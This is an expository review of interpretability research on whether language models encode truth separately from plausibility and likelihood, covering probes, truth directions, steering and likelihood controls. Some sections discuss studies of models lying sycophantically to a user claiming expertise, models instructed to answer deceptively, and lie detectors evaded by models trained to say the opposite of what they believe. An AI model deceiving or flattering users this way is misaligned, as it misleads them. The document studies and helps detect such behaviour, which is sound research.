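# Whether language models internally distinguish well-attested facts from plausible-sounding claims

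## What a model would have to tell apart, and how researchers look inside it

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a stretch of words, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, and it writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and starting over. Such a program can state a documented fact and an invention with equal fluency, so the wording of an answer is a poor guide to whether anything stands behind it. Researchers have therefore turned to the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, and asked whether those numbers differ between facts and inventions. This is harder to settle than it sounds, because facts and inventions differ from each other in several ways at once. Take four sentences of one form, from the material with which Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With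 Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested the stability of models' truth judgments:

- The city of Surat is located in India.
- The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic.
- The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean.
- The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates.

The sentence about Surat gives its correct location, but Palembang is actually in Indonesia. Bikini Bottom is the undersea town in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Norminsk and Jamoates are not real places; a name generator produced their names.

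### Six properties of a sentence

A sentence is true if the world is as the sentence describes it. This definition is enough for the claims about Surat and Palembang. For the other two, researchers often use a third label, "neither", for statements about fictional or invented things, which they treat as neither true nor false of the real world. This is a convention, and a philosopher could object that a claim about a nonexistent city is plainly false. The label is still useful because a model may well process an unknown name differently from a known error.

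Attestation is the support a claim has from independent and reliable sources. For example, atlases, censuses and newspapers all place Surat in India. Attestation can differ from truth. If nobody recorded how many people crossed a given bridge in Surat last Tuesday, the true number is unattested, and good sources have sometimes agreed on a mistake. But a model that learns from text can learn about Surat only from text, so attestation may be as close to truth as its training can bring it.

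Plausibility is how well a claim fits what usually happens. "Palembang is in Malaysia" is as false as the sentence about the Dominican Republic but much easier to believe. Plausibility is also more than an estimate of probability. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people gave impossible and inconceivable events practically the same near-zero likelihood but could still tell the two kinds apart.

A text's likelihood is the probability a language model assigns to it. Likelihood correlates with plausibility, according to *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), but it also depends on wording, so a false statement can be more likely than a true one. For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) report in *The Geometry of Truth* that after the words "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, even though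 that ending makes the sentence false.

Familiarity is how often a name or claim appeared in a model's training data, whether or not the claim is true. A popular myth is therefore much more familiar than an obscure fact. Fictional status is a separate property. The sentence about Bikini Bottom is correct within the story it comes from, whereas Norminsk doesn't belong to any story.

| | True? | Attested? | Plausible? | Likelihood of its type | Familiar names? | Fictional? |
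|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surat | yes | yes | yes | highest | yes | no |
| Palembang | no | no | hardly | second | yes | no |
| Bikini Bottom | neither | only as part of a cartoon | inside the cartoon | third | yes | yes |
| Norminsk | neither | no | nothing to go on | lowest | no | invented, but in no story |

The likelihood column gives the average order that Dies and colleagues measured across 21 models, using only the words that name the place or other object. False sentences about real things were more probable than fictional ones, so likelihood cannot stand in for the true/false/neither distinction. The top two rows, Surat and Palembang, differ in truth, attestation, plausibility and likelihood all at once, so a difference in a model's internal numbers between them could reflect any of the four.

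### What next-token training rewards

In the main phase of training, a model predicts each next token in a passage of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal settings) to give the actual token a higher probability next time. This procedure includes no labels for truth, source quality or fiction. It does act directly on the probabilities the model outputs for tokens, but it doesn't require the model to record internally that a finished sentence was probable. A later phase commonly rewards answers that human raters prefer, which are not necessarily true.

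Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a sequence predictor could track truth, and that critics who deny this confuse the goal of a system with its means. Evolution selects for reproduction, but humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. The analogy shows only that truth-tracking is possible, and whether it improves next-token prediction depends on the text.

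Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out one way it could pay. Suppose every training example contains two claims, say a country's capital and a politician's nationality. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the correct answers can check the first claim. If it is right, the model can stake everything on the correct answer to the second, and if it is wrong, the model should spread its bets. When the number of possible answers is very large, the saving in prediction loss on the second answer is

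H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

That is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99, the value used for most of their reported results.

The argument applies only if real text clusters in this way. In a corpus of news articles with a factuality label on every event, Ravfogel and colleagues found that about 2.1% of the events with a definite label were certainly false, and that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as independence would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). The effect is real but small, and the labels record whether an event took place, which is not quite the same as whether the writer is reliable. Their toy world is also limited because it defines "truth" as the answer that occurs most often with a subject, so a falsehood that dominated the training text would count as true.

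*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) focuses on writers rather than individual claims. If truthful writers share recognisable features, identifying the kind of writer behind a passage helps to predict the rest of it. Source reliability can also affect what a model learns during training. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), a model was first trained on statements under two source tags, one reliable and one not. In a second round of ordinary next-token training, it learned new statements more fully when they carried the tag that had been reliable.

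The reasons a model would learn to track the remaining properties are easier to guess, though less well documented. Knowing what usually happens helps it predict new sentences about ordinary life. It can predict more confidently after a familiar name than after an unknown one. And once a passage has mentioned the fictional town of Bikini Bottom, the next line is more likely to contain a talking sponge than a population figure.

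### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector at "India" can pick up that the sentence concerns Surat. A small neural network then transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers have traced much of the recall of stored facts to these networks. Both steps add their result to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

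h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + network output,

where h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given token and layer is an activation, also called a hidden state. The last layer's activation at the last token determines the prediction of the next one. Everything relevant to that prediction has to reach that spot, and on the way there it may be open to measurement.

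### The instruments

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations alone. The simplest version for truth needs nothing beyond averaging. Run the model on many true and many false statements, record one activation for each (often at the full stop), and compute

direction = mean of the true activations − mean of the false activations.

A new statement's score is the dot product of this direction with its activation, measured from the midpoint between the two averages. For example, if activations had just two numbers, with a true average of (3, 1) and a false average of (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A new activation of (2.5, 4) is (0.5, 3) from the midpoint and scores 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, which puts it on the true side. The second number does not affect the score, because its average is the same in both groups. The direction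 includes anything that differs on average, so if the true statements happened to be longer, the probe would partly measure length.

Researchers often report a probe's success as AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For a probe that separates true statements from false ones, 0.8 means that the true statement gets the higher score in four out of five random pairs. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the ranking is backwards. AUROC is calculated without a cutoff between positive and negative cases, so a high value doesn't show where to set one.

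Unlike a probe, which finds only what its builder has labelled, a sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, and its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of too many features. People can often interpret these features; one might respond to cities, another to negation. But the dictionary depends partly on the autoencoder, not just on the model being studied. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that did not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activated instead, and two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point can learn substantially different features from the same data.

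Researchers can also intervene on a model by steering it, which means adding a multiple of some direction to its activations while it runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. If adding a truth direction makes the model label false statements as true, the direction has some causal influence on the label. But the effect may come from disturbing several features at once, and a direction that works on one task can fail on another.

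Researchers use causal tracing to find where in a model information affects the output. They run the model on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and record how the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this with Llama-2-13B, using one prompt that said Chicago is in Canada and another that said Toronto is, both asking for TRUE or FALSE. Copying activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run shifted the answer towards TRUE when the activations came from the city's name, from the end of the statement, including its full stop, or from just before the answer. The end of the statement is the most interesting of these because the model has processed the whole claim but has not yet begun to answer.

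### Four tests for an internal signal

Even if a probe for truth works, four questions could remain: whether the property can really be decoded from the activations, whether the signal is separate from likelihood, whether the probe transfers to new material, and whether the model uses the signal. Herrmann and Levinstein set similar standards for calling a representation belief-like (accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use) and treat them as matters of degree, which seems sensible here too.

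Decoding is the easiest to achieve. A flexible enough probe can learn almost any labels, so careful studies also train it on randomly assigned ones and count only how much more accurate it is on the real labels. Even then, a probe may succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property being studied. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may instead be identifying the word itself, since a word's identity helps predict its category.

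Likelihood is the obvious proxy for truth. On plain statements about cities, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the log-probability Llama-2-70B gave to the text correlated at r = .85, so a pure likelihood detector would look like a good truth detector. After they inserted "not", the correlation was −.63, so using both kinds of sentence helps separate truth from likelihood. Activations can in principle hold information beyond likelihood. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe to recognise grammatical sentences. Its scores correlated only weakly with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences, and it judged grammar better than those probabilities did.

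A signal distinct from likelihood may still not track truth. Test sets have to use settled, uncontroversial statements, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark concede that their data cannot separate truth from these other properties. Testing a probe on new material sometimes shows that it tracks something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss earlier probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once negated sentences were included, even after some training on other negated sentences. But such a failure is stronger evidence against the probe than against the model, which might hold the information in a form the probe missed.

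An activation can contain information that no later layer uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's main task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer-grained test on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked these in two ways, by alignment with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. Of the 90 flips they tallied, 86 went from True to False, so the shared features pushed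 the answer towards True regardless of the facts.

A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping some middle-layer activations in image models changed the models' count of objects, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may use a signal even if removing it changes nothing, because the model may carry a second copy elsewhere.

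## Truth directions: how they are found and how far they generalize

One of the first attempts to find a truth signal in activations used no labels at all. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, started from the logical point that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Few other properties of a text obey that rule, so a search for a property that does might turn up truth. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?", answers it once with "Yes" and once with "No", and records an activation for each version. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, which removes the difference between the two words themselves. A probe turns the remaining vectors into p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities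 that the "Yes" version and the "No" version are true. Training minimises the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which grows as the sum of the two probabilities moves away from 1. A probe could bring it to zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a total loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for two probabilities of 0.5.

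Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of the probe on its activations did not. The method's weakness is that properties other than truth can also flip between the two versions, and the search may settle on a more prominent one, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out.

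Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels instead. They collected about 6,000 true and false statements on six topics, such as animals, cities and inventions, and trained a small neural network to classify the activations. To check that it wasn't just learning about particular topics, they trained it on five and tested it on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt this classifier for LLaMA-30B and got accuracies between 69% and 88% on the six topics. As mentioned earlier, these probes failed on negated sentences. Those trained only on affirmative sentences correctly classified just 37% to 41% of negated scientific facts.

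A probe that had found nothing would be right half the time, so these probes had found a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. One candidate is how strongly the words are associated, since "earth" is associated with "orbits the sun" whether or not there is a "not" between them.

### The mass-mean probe

Marks and Tegmark called the difference-of-averages method described earlier a mass-mean probe. They compared it with logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier. The two methods can find different directions, because the direction that best separates true statements from false ones is not necessarily the one along which the model represents truth.

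Suppose that activations have two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 1 from it, while some unrelated property, say how formal the sentence is, adds a varying amount f to both. The activation is then (±1 + f, f). The difference between the means is (2, 0), which is the direction truth really moves in, but scores along it are noisy because f gets into them. Subtracting the second number from the first removes f, so the direction (1, −1) sorts the statements perfectly, and a classifier fitted for accuracy will move towards it. Marks and Tegmark get the same benefit with a correction:

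score = θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x,

where x is the activation, θ the difference between the means, and Σ the covariance of the activations around the mean of their own class, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example, multiplying θ by Σ⁻¹ turns it towards (1, −1). They use the corrected score only for statements from the same dataset as the training data, since the nuisance variation may be different elsewhere. For new kinds of statement, and for steering, they use θ itself.

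Mass-mean directions can steer a model more strongly than logistic-regression directions. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B claims about the meanings of Spanish words and asked for TRUE or FALSE, while adding or subtracting a truth direction in the model's activations at the end of the claim. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false claims TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or true claims FALSE as confidently as it labels false ones. With a mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations, the effect was 0.85 for false claims and 0.97 for true ones. With the logistic-regression direction, it was 0.33 and 0.52, although the two probes classify such claims about equally well. The gap was much smaller in Llama-2-70B.

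The representation of statements comparing two numbers also changed with model size. In Llama-2-7B, these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The direction was the same for both only in the 70B model.

### What went wrong with negation

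Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the negation failures with two directions instead of one. The general direction, t_G, separates true from false in any sentence. The polarity direction, t_P, separates them one way in affirmative sentences and the opposite way in negated ones. If τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, an activation is roughly

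average + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along t_G + t_P, and negated ones along t_G − t_P. The dot product of these two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so how well a probe trained on affirmative sentences works on negated ones depends on which component is longer. If t_G is longer, the probe still works. If the two are equal in length, it does no better than chance, and if t_P is longer, it ranks false negated sentences above true ones. *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier estimating t_G from both kinds of sentence reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. In scenarios where the model itself had lied, it classified 95% of cases correctly, against 79% for logistic regression.

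The balance between the general and polarity directions changes from layer to layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 and the general direction about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33, and in the middle of the network the general direction explained the larger share. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked the negated versions almost perfectly backwards at layers 4 to 10, with an AUROC near 0, but ranked them correctly some layers later. The two-direction account may therefore describe a stage of processing more than a fixed feature of the model.

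The choice of layer cannot fully explain the failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann still saw it when they took activations from the last nine layers of LLaMA-30B. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attributed it to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes transferred on no topic in Llama-2-7B, on four in Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. The trend is plausible, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, even if it was barely better than chance. For Llama-3.1-8B they also used layers 12 and 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two components in balance, so probes on a later layer might have done better. When Bao and colleagues replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones,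 the probes' AUROC on animal facts fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were not creating the truth direction by themselves.

### Why a truth direction might form

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how a network could check a claim. Their network has a single attention layer followed by normalisation, a standard step that rescales an activation to a fixed length. It takes a subject, an attribute and a second subject, and predicts the second subject's attribute.

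When "France" is followed by "Paris" in the trained network, the subject adds roughly "minus France, plus Paris" to the residual stream and the attribute adds "plus France, minus Paris". These contributions cancel, leaving a short vector. When "France" is followed by "Rome", the sum is "minus France, plus Paris, plus Italy, minus Rome", and nothing cancels. If each of these terms has length 1 and they are all at right angles, the sum has length 0 for the true pair and 2 for the false one. Normalisation then rescales the vector, so when the first claim contributes less to its length, the stored answer for the second subject makes up more of the result and the prediction is more confident. Normalisation also makes truth linearly readable in this network, as a linear probe can separate true claims from false ones only after this step.

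Training went through two phases. In the main experiment, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% of examples correct, the network memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches. At that point it predicted the memorised attribute for the second subject whether or not the first claim was true. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, fairly abruptly, and at roughly the same time the network began to lower its confidence after a false claim. A network can't compare a claim with an answer it has not yet stored, so this order makes sense. Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers of two to nine layers trained on pairs of English sentences. But each of these networks was trained on only one relation, such as where people work, so we can't tell whether one direction would work for several relations.

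Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for signs of this mechanism in a pretrained model, Llama-3-8B. A linear classifier separated true from false sentences about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. When two false sentences preceded the test sentence instead of two true ones, the correct final word was about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. We would expect these results if the model tracks the truth of what it has just read, but they are not evidence that it does so by cancellation. The researchers present that mechanism as one possibility among others.

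### Five types of truth and two kinds of lie

Most of the statements so far have been simple facts about places, animals and words. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, cast the net wider, with five types of truth:

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
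| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an action is wrong | The opposite verdict |

Ying and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to generate about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types, then filtered them by hand. They took the ethical statements from an existing dataset. For most types, they presented each statement as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." They averaged the layer 33 activations over the reply and fitted probes by logistic regression.

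Probes scored above 0.95 AUROC within a type and also transferred well between types. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The fictional statements are true only within their stories, so what the types share cannot simply be truth about the real world.

Two further datasets did not fit this pattern. To test sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked them again with a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, they counted the new answer as a lie. For comparison, they used cases where the same user proposed the model's original answer. Probes trained on the five types scored about 0.55 on this dataset, barely above chance.

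One reason might be that some of these answers are not lies. An expert's opinion is evidence, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident at first, so in some cases it may have come to treat the user's answer as correct. In those cases, a truth probe should not flag the answer as false. Ying and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by keeping only questions on which the model's first answer had a probability above 0.5, or alternatively only those it had first answered correctly.

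The second dataset, expectation-inverted lying, begins with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements go against this request, so Ying and colleagues label them as lies. Probes trained on the five types again scored about 0.55 on this dataset. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It would have scored near 0 if it had picked up only literal truth, because the labels are reversed, and near 1 if it had picked up only compliance with the request, because a user who asks for a fact wants a true statement. The score of 0.28 suggests that it picked up both, but literal truth more strongly.

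Training a model as an assistant seems to separate sycophancy from the other types. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional data scored up to 0.74 on sycophantic lying, but in the chat versions they scored only 0.62 and 0.59. These probes used stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights, than the ones that scored 0.55. The Qwen models showed the same shift only with the stronger penalty, so the shift depends partly on how one fits the probe.

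### Comparing directions

Researchers have often compared two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Several concluded from near-zero cosines that models keep separate notions of truth for separate tasks. Ying and colleagues show why this can mislead. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, but the data varied noticeably along fewer than 100. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, yet they count fully in the cosine. The remedy is to weight the comparison by Σ, here the covariance of the test data:

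weighted cosine = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions. Take w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5), and suppose that only the first number varies in the data. The ordinary cosine is −24/26, or about −0.92, so the probes look like near-opposites. But they give every statement the same score up to a constant, and their weighted cosine is 1.

In the study, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC when probes were transferred between datasets (R² = 0.98), against 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine is algebraically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe sorts that data almost perfectly, another probe with closely matching scores must also do well. The result is good evidence against relying on ordinary cosines, but it does not explain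 why some types of truth share a direction and others don't.

Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated this. The first direction worked on every dataset, with accuracies from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a scenario where a model lies about insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked on one dataset but were close to chance on the rest. In a separate test, they erased the information that predicts one type and retrained probes on the others. These probes still worked on their own type but now transferred to only some of the others, which suggests that the types share directions in partly overlapping groups.

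The steering test used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same sort, such as another person's name. Ying and colleagues measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one. On average, type-specific directions raised it by 0.05, which improves the odds by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which worsens them by about 7%. The effects were larger where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost absent where it favoured the wrong one. So the type-specific directions worked better, but neither kind corrected many mistakes. The comparison also favours the type-specific directions, because the questions were all factual, while the general direction had to cover sycophancy as well.

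### Logical form, questions and arithmetic

A truth direction that depends on meaning should still separate true statements from false ones when their form changes. Bao and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes did better than chance, but on three topics they did clearly worse with "or". That may be because a true "or" sentence can contain a false statement.

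The same probes transferred to question answering, including trivia and exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues also used one probe to filter trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 55.3% of which were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that about four in five of the rejected answers were wrong, but that the filter caught only about a third of all the wrong answers. That is useful for a probe trained without any trivia questions, but it is far too low for reliable fact-checking.

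Probes transfer much less well when the model has to work out whether a statement is true. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new ones, so their truth was partly readable from the model's activations. But a probe trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city version. With two cities, the model can compare two facts directly instead of counting. In arithmetic, truth was easy to read from activations for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", but probes trained on two-step expressions scored below 0.65 on three-step ones.

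These failures are hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not measure whether the models could do the tasks. If a model can't work out a three-step expression in a single pass, it has no internal representation of whether the answer is correct for a probe to detect. The longer statements also involved harder tasks, which makes the effects of length and difficulty hard to separate. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

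Truth directions can depend on what the prompt asks the model to do, as well as on the task. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question. They measured the angle with ordinary cosine similarity, so it is weak evidence on its own. Stronger evidence is that, in some layers, probes trained without the question did much worse on activations recorded with it. But the question also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts. They transferred weakly without it and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it.

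### One direction or many

Much of the dispute over whether models have one truth direction or many is about what counts as a truth direction. If it only has to distinguish true from false statements in every dataset of a varied collection, at least one exists. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that probes transfer much better after training on more than 40 datasets than after training on one, and Ying and colleagues' joint probe later gave a consistent result. But such a direction need not correspond to anything general in the model. Suppose that truth about geography changes only the first number of an activation, and truth about arithmetic only the second. The direction (1, 1) distinguishes true from false statements on both subjects, although the model represents the two kinds of truth separately. Ying and colleagues suggest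 that their general direction may be such a combination, which would explain why it detects falsehoods but steers poorly. In an online discussion of his paper, Bürger likewise conceded that the general direction might be a combination of other features. Truth and falsehood may not even be opposite ends of a single line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) studied 16 models and found that the directions for the two were not exact opposites.

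A stricter requirement is that a truth direction should work on kinds of statement that were not used to find it. In the more capable models, it often does for plain facts. It fails for sycophancy and counting, and *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that probes are fragile even when only the wording of a statement changes. The problem persists in more capable models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters. The detectors improved with model capability on lies induced by a prompt, but those that read activations did much worse on models trained to say the opposite of what they believed.

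The evidence fits a set of partly shared truth directions better than a single direction or a separate one for every task. In practice, the number of directions matters less than the range of statements a probe has been tested on. If a probe scores well on statements about capitals and chromosomes, that is a good reason to trust it on statements about rivers, but not on an answer the model gave to please a user.

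## Whether the truth signal is separate from plausibility and fluency

A probe can do well on capitals and chromosomes without measuring truth, because true statements also tend to be the ones a model finds likelier. Suppose that activations have just two numbers, one for truth and one for likelihood, and that each is either 1 or −1. A true and likely statement is then (1, 1), and a false and unlikely one is (−1, −1). If the training data contain only these two kinds, the mass-mean direction is

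(1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (2, 2).

A probe with direction (2, 2), where the first coordinate represents truth and the second likelihood, sorts the training data perfectly. But a true statement that is unlikely, (1, −1), scores 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0, and a false statement that is likely, (−1, 1), also scores 0, so the probe can't tell them apart. If we add enough of these statements to make all four combinations of truth and likelihood equally common in the training data, the average true activation becomes (1, 0) and the average false one (−1, 0). The direction is then (2, 0), which gives every true statement a score of 2 and every false one −2.

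Real training data usually fall somewhere in between. If truth and likelihood correlate at r, the direction is (2, 2r), and the unlikely truth scores 2 − 2r. That is above zero unless the correlation is perfect, but this result depends on truth and likelihood having equally large effects on the activations. If likelihood shifts its number by 3 instead of 1, the direction becomes (2, 6r), and the unlikely truth, now (1, −3), scores 2 − 18r. Any correlation above 1/9 then puts it on the false side. So a probe trained on slightly unbalanced data can score unlikely truths below likely falsehoods, and we only find out by testing it on such cases.

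### Controls for likelihood

Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on likelihood alone. They used LLaMA-13B to generate 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, each ending in either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. The passages include a blurb for a market report on knitted sweaters and a programmer's question about Python, so the last token changes how likely the text is but not whether it is true. If the truth direction were a likelihood direction, a probe trained on these passages should also separate true statements from false ones.

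The likelihood probe identified true statements only where truth and likelihood are positively correlated. It was accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, where truth and the log-probability from Llama-2-70B correlate at r = .95. It did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those with a negative correlation, such as the negated Spanish statements (r = −.89). Truth probes trained on statements and their negations do not show this reversal, so they must be using something besides likelihood.

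The steering results are harder to interpret. In Llama-2-13B, the mass-mean direction from the likelihood passages had an effect of 0.70 on false claims and 0.54 on true ones, where 1 is a complete switch of the model's label. The truth direction from city statements and their negations had a stronger effect, but Marks and Tegmark were still surprised that the likelihood direction worked so well. However, they steered only on affirmative claims about Spanish words, where truth and likelihood nearly coincide, so pushing the model towards "likely" may have been much the same as pushing it towards "true". Negated claims would have been a better test. The likelihood passages also vary the likelihood of one token, whereas a sentence can be unlikely for many other reasons.

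In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) reused these passages with Llama-3.1-8B. They compared probes on activations with probes on "centroids", vectors that summarise how a component's output responds to changes in its input. The centroid probes were trained only on likelihood, but they transferred better to datasets of true and false statements. Walker and colleagues count this in favour of centroids, but it could equally mean that centroids mix truth and likelihood more than activations do.

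A stronger control deliberately makes false answers more likely than true ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a quiz that rewards mistakes. Each round contains a simple question, such as whether 9 is a prime number, along with the correct answer, and a wrong reply earns a point. In the paper's example, the prompt shows 16 rounds with mostly wrong replies before the 17th question. By then the wrong reply is almost certain, with an average log-likelihood of −0.001, compared with −4.383 for the correct reply. The wrong reply was also the more likely one in every pair.

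The researchers compared nine other probes, some new and some from earlier work, with a version of the plain truth probe, which is trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. On Llama-3.3-70B, the plain probe still ranked correct replies above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.982. The other probes ranged from 0.399 to 1.000. The weakest was trained on true statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. Because all the statements were true, the labels contained no information about truth. But a true statement is more likely after an instruction to be honest, so the probe may well have learned likelihood instead.

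The quiz prints the correct answer next to each question, so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the reply matches the answer in the prompt. The score of 0.982 is good evidence that the plain truth probe does not depend on likelihood, but weaker evidence that it detects knowledge stored in the model.

### Possible, impossible and nonsensical events

A text's likelihood is different from the plausibility of the event it describes. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) used four kinds of event to look for plausibility in activations. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable because yesterday isn't the sort of thing that could chill a drink in any world.

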